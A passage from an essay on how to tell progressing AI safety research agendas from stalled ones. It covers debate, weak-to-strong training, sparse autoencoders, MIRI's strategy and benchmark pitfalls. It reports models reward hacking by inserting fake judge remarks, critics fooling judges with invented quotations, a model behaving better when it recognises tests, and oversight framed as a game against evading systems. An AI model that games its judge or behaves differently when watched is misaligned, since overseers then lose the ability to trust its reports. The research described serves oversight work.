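Without a critic, the model's rewards from the judge rose while its accuracy fell, a failure known as reward hacking. The model began to insert remarks written as if they came from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such remarks.

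In the debate version, a copy of the model criticised each solution and earned whatever reward the solver lost. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and then stayed near the peak. Staying near the peak is more useful than the extra two points, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

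But Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of the critiques, because in early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time. They write that "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They also mention concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to fool the judge with baseless objections.

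Limiting length is a fairly mild patch. Irving's debaters already had a limit on their statements, and Khan had used word limits because AI judges favour long answers. But a limit may leave a critic without room to explain a subtle error, and the limits are known to work only up to 150 words, the longest that Kenton and colleagues tried.

They also predicted that a judge unable to solve the problems itself would depend more on the debate, and so would gain from an extra round in which the solver answers the critic. They tested this by preventing the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limiting the verdict to fewer than fifty words. As predicted, the rebuttal then helped, and it nearly restored the accuracy that the stronger judge had achieved without one. This supports Irving's theory better than the findings of Elasky and Arnesen do, but the debaters' behaviour was less reassuring.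 With the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the solver replied in capital letters.

### Errors that nobody can find

The debate about prime numbers works because Bob can always tell which of Alice's counts is wrong. In 2020 Beth Barnes pointed out that he might not be able to find the error in other debates. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes this as the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater hides a flaw where refuting it would take far too much work.

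Suppose Alice defends a false claim in a debate with a 100-step argument that has one wrong step, and neither she nor her opponent, Bob, can find it. Bob knows that the conclusion is false, but he has to attack a particular step, and a random guess has a 1% chance of being right. He will probably attack a sound step and lose. If the judge sided with Bob whenever he disputed the conclusion of a long argument, a dishonest Bob could defeat true claims in the same way.

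Theorists have responded by changing the rules of debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses a related weakness of the original theory, which assumed that the honest debater could carry out an exponential number of steps. For a problem with 100 yes-or-no choices, that could mean about 10³⁰ steps. Under the new rules, the honest debater can win with work that grows only as a power of the problem's size, even if the dishonest debater does exponentially more. They also cover systems that behave partly at random, which the original rules did not.

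In 2025 the same three researchers proposed another version, called prover–estimator debate, to deal with obfuscated arguments. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then chooses the claim whose estimate she thinks is most wrong, and the debate continues with that claim. In the example, Bob can give each of the 100 steps a probability of 99%. If Alice doesn't know where the error is either, she can't pick out the step he has misjudged.

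The guarantee holds only for stable arguments, those whose conclusions change little when the estimates change slightly. The 100-step argument is not stable. If every step has to be true and the steps are independent, estimates of 99% per step give the conclusion a probability of 37%, while estimates of 99.9% give it 90%. A judge would have to trust Bob's estimates to within a fraction of a percentage point. An argument that reaches its conclusion by several separate routes is more likely to be stable. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) therefore describes the result as an analysis of when such debates remain sound, rather than as a general solution.

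These theories are more than ad hoc repairs because they specify which arguments a judge can safely rely on, and they imply that a dishonest model should not gain by hiding errors in those arguments. They also narrow the original claim, since the guarantee does not cover long chains of reasoning in which every step matters, and much scientific and mathematical work may take that form. But unlike the invented Birch group, Brown-Cohen and colleagues stated a general condition before anyone had tested the method, so other researchers can check whether useful arguments meet it.

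Nobody seems to have confirmed the new predictions yet. Guan and Hou trained small models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, to play the prover–estimator game, but the models failed to learn it. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with its main claim, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% to everything. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way such models learn. Their experiment can't distinguish this from the simpler explanation that the models were too weak to play. They also did not measure whether the models hid errors, so the theory's main claim is still untested.

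### Learning more than the teacher knows

In weak-to-strong generalization, developers train a strong model directly on a weaker supervisor's answers, without debate, and hope that it learns the task rather than the supervisor's mistakes. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by training GPT-4 on labels from the much weaker GPT-2. GPT-4 could have ended up performing as badly as GPT-2, but it performed better, which showed that weak supervision can bring out abilities that the supervisor lacks.

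Researchers score such experiments by the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).

In the original use, the floor is the weak supervisor's accuracy, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct answers. A score of 0% means the strong model is no more accurate than its supervisor, and 100% means the supervisor's mistakes did not lower the strong model's accuracy.

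Kenton and colleagues report a score of this kind for their 2026 experiment, but with a different floor. Debate training reached 74.74%, training without a critic reached 72.63%, and training on correct answers reached 77.30%. With training without a critic as the floor, debate recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67, or about 45% of the gap.

The judge could solve 66.70% of the same problems itself. With that as the floor, as in Burns's definition, debate recovered 8.04 of 10.60 points, or about 76%. Training without a critic recovered 5.93 points, or about 56%. By this measure, the model learned to outperform its judge mainly without debate. These are peak scores, though, and without a critic the model did not stay at its peak. Readers can compare two figures for the gap recovered only if they know which floor each one uses.

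Work on weak-to-strong generalization has since spread to vision models and multi-step reasoning. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) also cites papers on whether the effect holds despite misleading correlations in the data and new kinds of input. Both matter for safety because human supervisors make systematic mistakes, and a capable model may learn to predict those mistakes instead of ignoring them. Another worry is that today's strong models were trained on a great deal of human writing about the test tasks, so weak labels may only have to bring out knowledge the models already have. There might be less of that knowledge to bring out on questions that no person has answered.

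### What happens as the gap grows

The hard core doesn't specify how much weaker the judge may be. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to make this measurable by treating oversight as a game between an overseer and the system it oversees. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated D points below an opponent wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400)),

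so a player who is 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. Each model gets separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight. These ratings rise in a straight line with its general ability, except at the extremes, where it is too weak to play at all or too strong to improve.

Engels and colleagues fitted this model to four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a contest about hidden flaws in computer code, and a war game. According to a summary by Elasky and colleagues, oversight succeeded most often in debate for a given gap in ability, but in every game it succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

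One possible remedy is to oversee in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Adding stages makes each one easier but creates more chances of failure, so there is a best number of stages. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the rules give the overseer a head start of 400 points, and the system to be checked is 400 points stronger than the first trusted model. In a single stage, the two sides are level and oversight succeeds half the time. With one model in between, each overseer is ahead by 200 points and succeeds 76% of the time, so both stages succeed 58% of the time. With two models in between, the chance that all three stages succeed falls to 56%. Even the best chain in this example therefore fails about four times in ten.

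A formula like this makes the hard core easier to test, because it gives a specific success rate for each gap, and that rate can turn out to be wrong. Researchers could fit the curves to existing models and predict the result for the next generation before testing it, much as Bartoldson and colleagues did with their formula for adversarial training.

The rule Elasky and colleagues found partly conflicts with this picture. A bigger gap makes it more likely that the critic knows something the judge doesn't, which should make debate more useful. But it may make the critic's claims harder for the judge to check. Experiments that vary only the gap could show which effect is larger.

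### Progressive, with a stagnant part

On tasks where someone knows the right answer, research on debate meets Lakatos's conditions. Michael expected judges to become more accurate as debaters improved, and Khan and Arnesen found that they did. Kenton and colleagues correctly expected an extra round to help a weaker judge. Their training results also support the idea behind debate, that an opponent can keep a model from deceiving its judge, as long as the opponent has a word limit.

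Scalable oversight has a weaker record than adversarial training in one respect, because researchers repeatedly changed the set-up after disappointing results. They first hid the story from the judge, which led to a prediction that came true. Later they limited when debate should help, using a rule about critics and judges that still needs to be tested on pairs of models that weren't used to find it.

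Much of the favourable evidence also comes from an overlapping group of researchers. Bowman worked on the studies led by Parrish, Michael and Khan, and Jonah Brown-Cohen, who led the theoretical work, was on both of Kenton's teams. These researchers deserve credit for publishing null results, but newer teams, including Carro's and Liu's, reported more mixed findings in 2026.

Nobody has the evidence that would settle some of the agenda's claims. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) sets out what a company would have to show before relying on debate to stop an AI system that does research from sabotaging that research. The model must be good at debate, success at debate must imply that it is mostly honest, it must stay honest once deployed, and its work must tolerate some errors. Existing experiments provide evidence on the model's skill at debate and a little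 on whether this skill implies honesty. They provide almost no evidence about a system that understands its judge's weaknesses much better than present models do.

Branahl's category of stagnant programmes fits that last question reasonably well, because answering it requires a system that researchers may not have. But lacking such a system becomes a weaker excuse as models improve. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer that the human judge could not have produced, so researchers can compare the judge's verdict with the truth however strong the model is.

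Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open issue is whether debate's benefits transfer to questions that no person or program can check. Better models will not settle this by themselves, because on a question of values, for example, there would still be nothing to compare the debate's verdict with. The case for trusting the verdict would have to rest on results from questions with known answers.

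Obfuscated arguments don't fit the category at all. Guan and Hou recommend testing debate on deep arguments with hidden flaws. Researchers could build such arguments today and keep the location of each flaw to themselves. They could then measure how often an honest debater wins, and whether the prover–estimator rules help. The experiment would need more capable models than Guan and Hou used, but not superhuman ones.

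## What happened when researchers judged their own agenda to have stalled?

Researchers working on debate changed their experiments after disappointing results. Two other alignment groups instead publicly scaled back work they had spent years on. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did so in March 2025, after a much simpler method beat the sparse autoencoders it had been developing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for mathematical work on alignment, scaled back one research programme in 2020 and parted with the team behind another in 2024, mainly because its leaders thought time was running out. Researchers have strong reasons, including their own careers, to think well of their agendas, so what changed their minds deserves close attention.

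### What sparse autoencoders were supposed to do

In Gemma 2 9B, the Google model used in the March 2025 tests, each list of numbers that the model computes for a token has 3,584 entries. People can't read these lists directly, because a single entry usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a list x as a sum of patterns:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M.

Each d is a fixed pattern called a feature, each f is the strength of that feature in this list, and b is a constant. There are far more features than entries in the list (M was about 131,000 in one of the team's experiments), but most have zero strength for any given token. To achieve this, developers train the autoencoder to reconstruct x closely while penalising it for every feature it uses. They then try to name each feature by looking at the texts in which it is active. One feature might respond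 to legal language and another to France.

The autoencoder appealed to researchers in large part because they didn't have to tell it which concepts to look for. They hoped it would find the concepts the model really uses, so that they could check the model's internal activity for signs of deception or hidden goals. The agenda's hard core was the claim that a model's activity consists of features people can understand, and that training for sparsity will find them.

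There is no list of a model's true features to check the results against, so researchers tracked how closely an autoencoder reconstructed x for a given number of active features, and whether people or other models could explain the features it found. Both scores can be misleading. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who reported the team's results, describe an autoencoder in which a few thousand unreadable features reconstruct x and all the others detect particular pairs of words. With 131,000 features, about 97% could be easy to explain while revealing almost nothing about the model.

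### A test against a simple probe

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with problems like deception, they should already be useful for something. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised by a jailbreak. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's raw activations and needs no autoencoder. Anthropic later used the same kind of weighted sum in its safeguards.

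The team expected the probe to do well on familiar kinds of request but predicted that a detector built from a few autoencoder features would beat it on unfamiliar ones. A probe with thousands of weights can pick up quirks of its training examples, while a detector limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to.

They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test set included jailbreaks kept out of training and requests that looked harmful but were innocent, such as asking for synonyms for the words in a passage. The scores below give the chance that a detector rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

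| Detector | Familiar kinds of request | Unfamiliar requests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's raw numbers | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit even the training examples | Worse than the probe, though sometimes close |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the probe |
| Linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction | About 0.002 below the first probe | About 0.05 below the first probe |

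The prediction failed. The last row also suggests that the autoencoder was discarding useful information. On unfamiliar requests, the probe on the reconstruction misranked about one pair in twenty, compared with about one in a thousand for the probe on raw numbers.

Smith and colleagues suspected that their autoencoders' training data included too few conversations, so they trained them further on chat data. This closed only about half of the gap.

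The autoencoders did also help by exposing a quirk in the training data. One of the features that best separated the two groups of training examples responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless group contained questions. The team removed this and other quirks before comparing the detectors, which presumably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

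### From one failure to a change of course

Smith and colleagues didn't think this result alone justified a change of direction, because it had several possible explanations. "Harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The autoencoder might have missed the right concepts, or learned accidental patterns just as readily. They also began to doubt whether even a perfect autoencoder should beat a linear probe at this task. As with a failed prediction in astronomy, they could blame several assumptions and keep the hard core.

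They changed course because autoencoders were also doing poorly in other tests. Separate projects had disappointing results when they used autoencoders to steer models or remove knowledge from them. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found that linear probes were better than autoencoders at detecting deceptive behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic found that autoencoders had a slight advantage in detecting biological misuse, but most of the other successes involved rather contrived tasks. Smith and colleagues argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, "it should not be so hard to find compelling scenarios where they beat baselines".

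Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for such scenarios across many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* According to Smith and colleagues, autoencoders rarely beat other methods, and did so mainly when many of the training labels were wrong and perhaps when there were few examples. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall that promising results kept disappearing once they had found a strong simple method for comparison. Simple methods could also find flaws in datasets, which was the only task where autoencoders had helped Smith's team.

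The two studies were not independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. But they had put a lot of work into autoencoders, so any bias would probably have favoured the method. The researchers wrote that they had "really wanted" autoencoders to win.

The team gave autoencoder research a lower priority but said it might return to it if someone made significant progress on the method's main flaws. It also predicted that developers could use linear probes to monitor advanced models with little compute. In 2026, team member János Kramár was the lead author of the paper on Gemini's probes, some of which Google had already deployed.

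### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* drew a broader lesson from the team's work on autoencoders, which had taken up much of its 2024. The team thought it had made "significant tactical errors". It had kept improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity without knowing how good a reconstruction it needed or what a better one would let it do. The researchers felt they had learned far more from practical tests like the one on harmful requests.

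The team now recommends choosing a "proxy task", an objective test on current models that should track progress towards a safety goal. It advises researchers to try the simplest methods on the task first and develop new ones only if those fail. They may still explore out of curiosity, but only for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks. If they then can't find a task that their discovery helps with, they should usually move on.

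The main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour, but the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Autoencoders did no better than this simple technique, although researchers had hoped they would find cleaner directions.

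Nanda (2025) used the same example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to explain why his team had given up trying to understand models completely. A summary of his interview with Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast calls the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

This policy is close to asking for novel predictions, but the team lets researchers choose the proxy task after making a discovery. Someone who can search many tasks for one that suits a finding will sometimes succeed by luck, as a group can by trying twenty worthless defences and reporting the one that passes. The result is more convincing if the researchers say what they expect before running the test, which the team recommends in some cases.

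The time limit could also stop good work. A project supervised by Jack Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic group behind the Sonnet test, began with the vague question of what a model's "assistant" character is. Its members tried things for a month or two before they found a useful internal direction. Google DeepMind's researchers acknowledge the group's success but attribute it partly to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

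### The case for continuing

Some successes of sparse autoencoders are hard to compare with the results of a probe, because someone has to decide in advance what a probe will look for. Researchers used autoencoders to discover that models have internal signals for whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. By strengthening or weakening these signals, they could make a model invent answers or decline to answer easy questions. Other researchers used autoencoders to find a goal that colleagues had hidden in a model, and to discover that models plan ahead.

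Kenny Peng and colleagues based their 2026 paper, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, on this distinction. They concede that autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts but consider them especially powerful for finding unknown ones. Google DeepMind's team had reached much the same view.

The narrower claim fits the results so far, but its supporters proposed it after seeing them. To make it progressive in Lakatos's sense, they would have to show that autoencoders also beat simple methods in new searches for unknown concepts. Planting a hidden goal in a model is a fair test, because the people who planted it know the answer. In the first such test, searching the training data by meaning also worked well, so autoencoders may not have been necessary.

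Other evidence from 2026 counts more directly against the original hope. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data built from features the researchers chose, so they could check the results against the true features, which isn't possible with a language model. Three of the four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of the true features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Artificial data may not closely resemble a language model's activity, but the test shows that a fairly good reconstruction can miss most of the features that produced the data.

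Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older ambition without relying on autoencoders. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he argues that researchers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. That matters if future models are very different from current ones. As evidence of progress, he compares circuits, the parts of a network that together produce a particular behaviour. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

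However, the team trained new, small models to be easy to understand, while the 2022 researchers studied an existing one. Gao also says that every current technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of understanding, so researchers have to use weaker tests. The strictest tests at least give the agenda a public target that it hasn't reached. A critic replied that full understanding is probably impossible, because being certain about one part of a model requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else.

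Others objected to the pragmatic standard itself. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) warns that if interpretability always has to beat methods that ignore a model's internals, researchers will drop work that improves understanding in favor of whatever improves the score. Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) answered Nanda with a story about Venetian glassmakers. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, also from December 2025, argues that both sides are missing something.

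The objection to the scoring has some merit for research meant to pay off much later. It is weaker for sparse autoencoders, because their own supporters had expected them to help with practical tasks, and the team judged the agenda by testing that expectation.

### Two programmes at MIRI

Outsiders had nothing comparable to measure in much of MIRI's work. Since 2014 MIRI had worked on agent foundations, the mathematics of how an intelligent system should reason when it is part of the world it reasons about. Standard theories of rational choice handle such a system badly because it is smaller than its surroundings and has to predict its own behaviour.

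*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) describes the purpose of MIRI's research as "deconfusion", or learning to think about a subject without talking nonsense. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gives infinity as an example. A child who accepts that 8 plus infinity equals infinity may subtract infinity from both sides and conclude that 8 equals 0. Mathematicians later found definitions that avoid such mistakes, and MIRI hoped to do the same for words like "optimization" and "alignment". Its results included logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

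In 2017 MIRI also began a separate programme to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method behind nearly all modern AI, that would make systems easier to understand and align. It kept most of this work secret in case the results helped people build dangerous AI. In the 2018 update, Soares admitted that the case for the research rested mostly on abstract arguments, with little to demonstrate, but he wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

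Two years later, Soares reported in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the secret programme had "largely failed". He didn't know whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory behind the work. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, no longer had enough hope in the programme to make it their main effort, partly because it was moving too slowly given how soon they thought very powerful AI might arrive. Soares still had some hope for the underlying theory.

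MIRI's agent foundations research continued after this statement, though people sometimes take the statement as a verdict on that research. The team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, but MIRI did not try to expand it.

In 2023, MIRI changed its strategy to put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments slowed AI development. It explained the change in a January 2024 update. Most of its researchers had answered a poll in autumn 2023, and their median estimate was that human-level AI was nine years away. The public had also responded better to warnings about AI than MIRI expected. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, dissented in a footnote. She thought research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that its experience with agent foundations could help regulators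 set safety standards.

In June 2024 MIRI announced that its agent foundations team would leave. It praised the team's "stellar work" but said Soares and Yudkowsky had become more pessimistic about such research producing significant results soon enough. By December, MIRI (2024) said that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

### The replies from people who carried on

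Abram Demski, one of the researchers who lost their jobs, kept working on the same problems. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he describes his main programme as finding out when an AI system that can rewrite itself will preserve its safe properties. This is difficult because the system would have to trust a successor whose behaviour it can't predict in detail. People also face this problem when deciding whether to trust an AI system more intelligent than they are.

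Demski disagreed with how MIRI had done research, but did not try to show that it was wrong about the time left. In his experience, secret work lacked the feedback that public work gets, and he thought, unlike some colleagues, that this had slowed the work considerably. If he is right, MIRI's own secrecy policy caused some of the slow pace that discouraged its leaders.

Another reader of the June announcement saw a tension in MIRI's position. MIRI wanted governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, and a halt would give researchers the time that agent foundations seemed to need. A staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and was glad agent foundations existed, but that its leaders no longer had enough hope in that work to fund it.

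In a later discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee giving a personal assessment called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of AI agents. The employee said the other research push had been a good bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". MIRI had parted with the agent foundations team even though it still valued the team's research.

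### What each verdict depended on

Google DeepMind's team relied mainly on a comparison that other researchers can repeat with a better autoencoder or another task, or challenge by arguing that the probe had an unfair advantage. If autoencoders began to beat strong simple methods on important tasks, the team would have a clear reason to change its mind.

MIRI relied on estimates of how long the research would take and how much time remained. Suppose a programme is making steady progress and needs fifteen more years (an invented figure). It is worth continuing if dangerous AI is thirty years away, but it will finish too late if dangerous AI is nine years away, MIRI's median estimate for human-level AI. The research is the same in both cases, so a programme can be progressive by Lakatos's criteria and still be too slow to finish in time.

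This makes MIRI's verdict harder to check. An outsider who expects powerful AI to arrive later could accept everything MIRI said about the pace of agent foundations research and still want to fund that research. Estimates of how long it will take are also uncertain, because nobody knows how many confusions remain or how hard they will be to resolve.

The two groups' reasons overlapped. Google DeepMind's team also considers time, since it wants its research to pay off within about ten years and gives particular weight to the possibility of very powerful AI within two to five. MIRI gave up its secret programme partly because of disappointing results, as well as the deadline. Its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said that MIRI had made "less concrete progress than we expected", though outsiders could not examine the results behind that judgement.

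### The missing record

MIRI had once made its expectations unusually easy to check. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Scott Garrabrant took over from Soares in forecasting how much progress MIRI would make that year in each area of its research. Outsiders can compare such forecasts with a group's results, but this is much less useful when the research is secret, because nobody outside can judge what the group achieved.

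Few groups keep even that much of a record. In 2023 Gavin, the lead author of a long index of AI safety agendas, complained that the field had "nearly no ratchet", meaning that its members lacked common knowledge of what others were working on, what they had abandoned or renamed, and why. He added that the active agendas had changed completely in the five years since he joined. His index couldn't fill this gap because it covered only agendas that someone had recently worked on, so an abandoned agenda would drop out of the next edition.

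Failures are also hard to find in the research literature. Before the 2025 tests, researchers had published several successes with sparse autoencoders, most of them detailed studies of a single example. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes "surprisingly few negative results". Smith and colleagues published their negative results as an informal post because they didn't think the material would make a good paper. Someone who read only journals and conference proceedings could have missed an important reason for the team's change of direction.

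Readers have asked MIRI for a fuller account. Someone replying to the June 2024 announcement requested a postmortem on agent foundations. During the 2025 fundraiser, a potential donor asked which projects had succeeded, how MIRI could tell, which had failed and what they had cost. The employee who answered gave opinions on three projects but no breakdown of costs. The employee said MIRI didn't publish complete lists mainly because it wanted donors who would let it try unusual things without justifying each one in detail, rather than because of secrecy.

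That may suit donors who already trust MIRI's judgement, but it is less helpful to other researchers. Someone with a new idea for replacing gradient descent can find out that MIRI spent about three years on something similar and gave up, but not what MIRI tried or where the work went wrong.

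## Which observable signs separate progress from degeneration?

Few groups publish the kind of record that MIRI's donors asked for, so a funder usually has to judge an agenda from its papers and from what outsiders can measure. The cases so far suggest nine things to check:

1. Retest gap: the difference between the result a group reports and the result outsiders get.
2. Cost to break: the least time or money anyone has needed to defeat the newest version.
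3. Tests fixed in advance: the share of a group's main results that come from tests older than its method.
4. Scope: whether each version claims to work against more attackers, or on more tasks, than the last.
5. Forecasts: the share of recorded predictions that came true.
6. Gain over a baseline: how much better the method does than the simplest alternative.
7. Gain beyond capability: how much of an improvement remains after allowing for better models.
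8. Price in usefulness: the accuracy, completed tasks or computing power that users lose.
9. Repeated errors: the share of new failures whose cause was already in print.

### What outsiders find

The gap between the result a group reports and the result others get when they retest it shows how well the group can find faults in its own work. Madry's network lost three points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while the error-correcting-code defence lost more than fifty when Tramèr and colleagues attacked it. But a small gap doesn't make a method good, because a defence that is reported to have 10% robust accuracy and gets 10% in a retest is still nearly useless. A small gap also means little if the retesters didn't try very hard.

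The effort needed to break a defence can rise even while every defence eventually fails. It can also fall because attackers have better tools, even if the defence is no worse. Testers can separate changes in the defence from changes in the tools by running the same attacks, on the same budget, against the old and new versions. Some defences take very little effort to break. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini describes breaking a defence from a leading security conference by changing one character in the designers' own test, which cut the defence's accuracy from 92% to 5%.

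That defence also illustrates a repeated error. In its designers' test, accuracy rose under attack, which usually means that the attack is faulty. Counting such errors shows whether researchers are learning from failures, but people may disagree about what caused each one. A field with many newcomers may also keep repeating old mistakes even as its experienced groups improve.

### What a group commits itself to

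A group that chooses its test after seeing its results can usually find one that makes its work look good. Outsiders can often check whether this happened by comparing the date the test was chosen with the date of the results. For defences, the threat model, the attacker's budget and the scoring rule should be fixed in advance. Fixing a list of attacks is not enough, as Nasr and colleagues showed when they retested PIGuard.

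An old test can still measure the wrong thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a benchmark's scoring method predicted its agreement with other benchmarks better than its subject did. Good results on two safety tests may therefore reflect only a shared scoring method, such as using a language model as the judge.

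An outsider can track a claim's scope by writing down what each version allows an attacker to know, do and spend. A claim that narrows after a failed test is a bad sign, as it was for the invented Birch group. Anyone can make a broad claim, so a wider one should count as progress only after it has survived a retest.

Counting hits and misses is not enough to judge a forecast, because a forecast can miss when a field moves either faster or more slowly than expected. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. Forecasters expected models to solve 12.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022, but the true figure was 50.3%. They also expected 70.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the best network reached only 66.6%.

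In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) also checked the reasons behind his later forecasts. He had listed likely causes of improvement in mathematics and roughly estimated the size of each, and he later found that he had overlooked larger training sets. This is closer to what Lakatos wanted, because it tests an explanation as well as a number. Groups can still pad their record with safe predictions. A funder can guard against this by asking what someone who rejected the agenda's hard core would have predicted, and giving credit only where the group's prediction differs.

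### What the method adds

Google DeepMind's team learned the value of a simple baseline when a linear probe beat its sparse autoencoders. Even a program that ignores its input can be a useful baseline. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models read records of what AI agents did and label the unsafe ones. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model finds with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

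F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π).

In R-Judge π is 0.527, so this program scores 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. A developer who raised a model's score from 0.60 to 0.68 could report progress even though the model still scored below a program that doesn't read the records. Baselines mislead in the other direction, making a method look better than it is, when a group picks a weak one or doesn't tune it properly.

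Loss of usefulness matters because most defences can make a model safer by making it more cautious. Desai and colleagues found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones, so a refusal score means little by itself. The choice of tasks used to measure usefulness matters too, since questions about maths and logic did not reveal the damage that defence training did to models using tools.

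### Allowing for better models

A safety score can rise simply because models have become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines its title as presenting general improvements as progress on safety, and proposes a way to identify which benchmarks make this easy.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weights that make a weighted sum vary as much as possible across the models. Model i's capabilities score is

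Cᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂,

where each z is a rescaled score and each w is a weight. This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the twelve sets of scores.

Finally, they compared each model's rank by capabilities score with its rank on a safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

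Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Which answers people prefer (Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench) | 0.62 and 0.79 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Hard questions used in oversight research (GPQA, QuALITY) | 0.78 and 0.89 |
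| Older tests with misleading or altered text (AdvGLUE++, AdvGLUE, ANLI) | 0.46, 0.66 and 0.82 |
| Social bias (BBQ's ambiguous questions, CrowS-Pairs, Discrim-Eval) | −0.37, 0.29 and 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three sets of attacks) | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 to −0.81 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability, so a company could improve its scores on them just by training a larger model. A low correlation shows that a benchmark measures something other than capability, but not that the benchmark is good.

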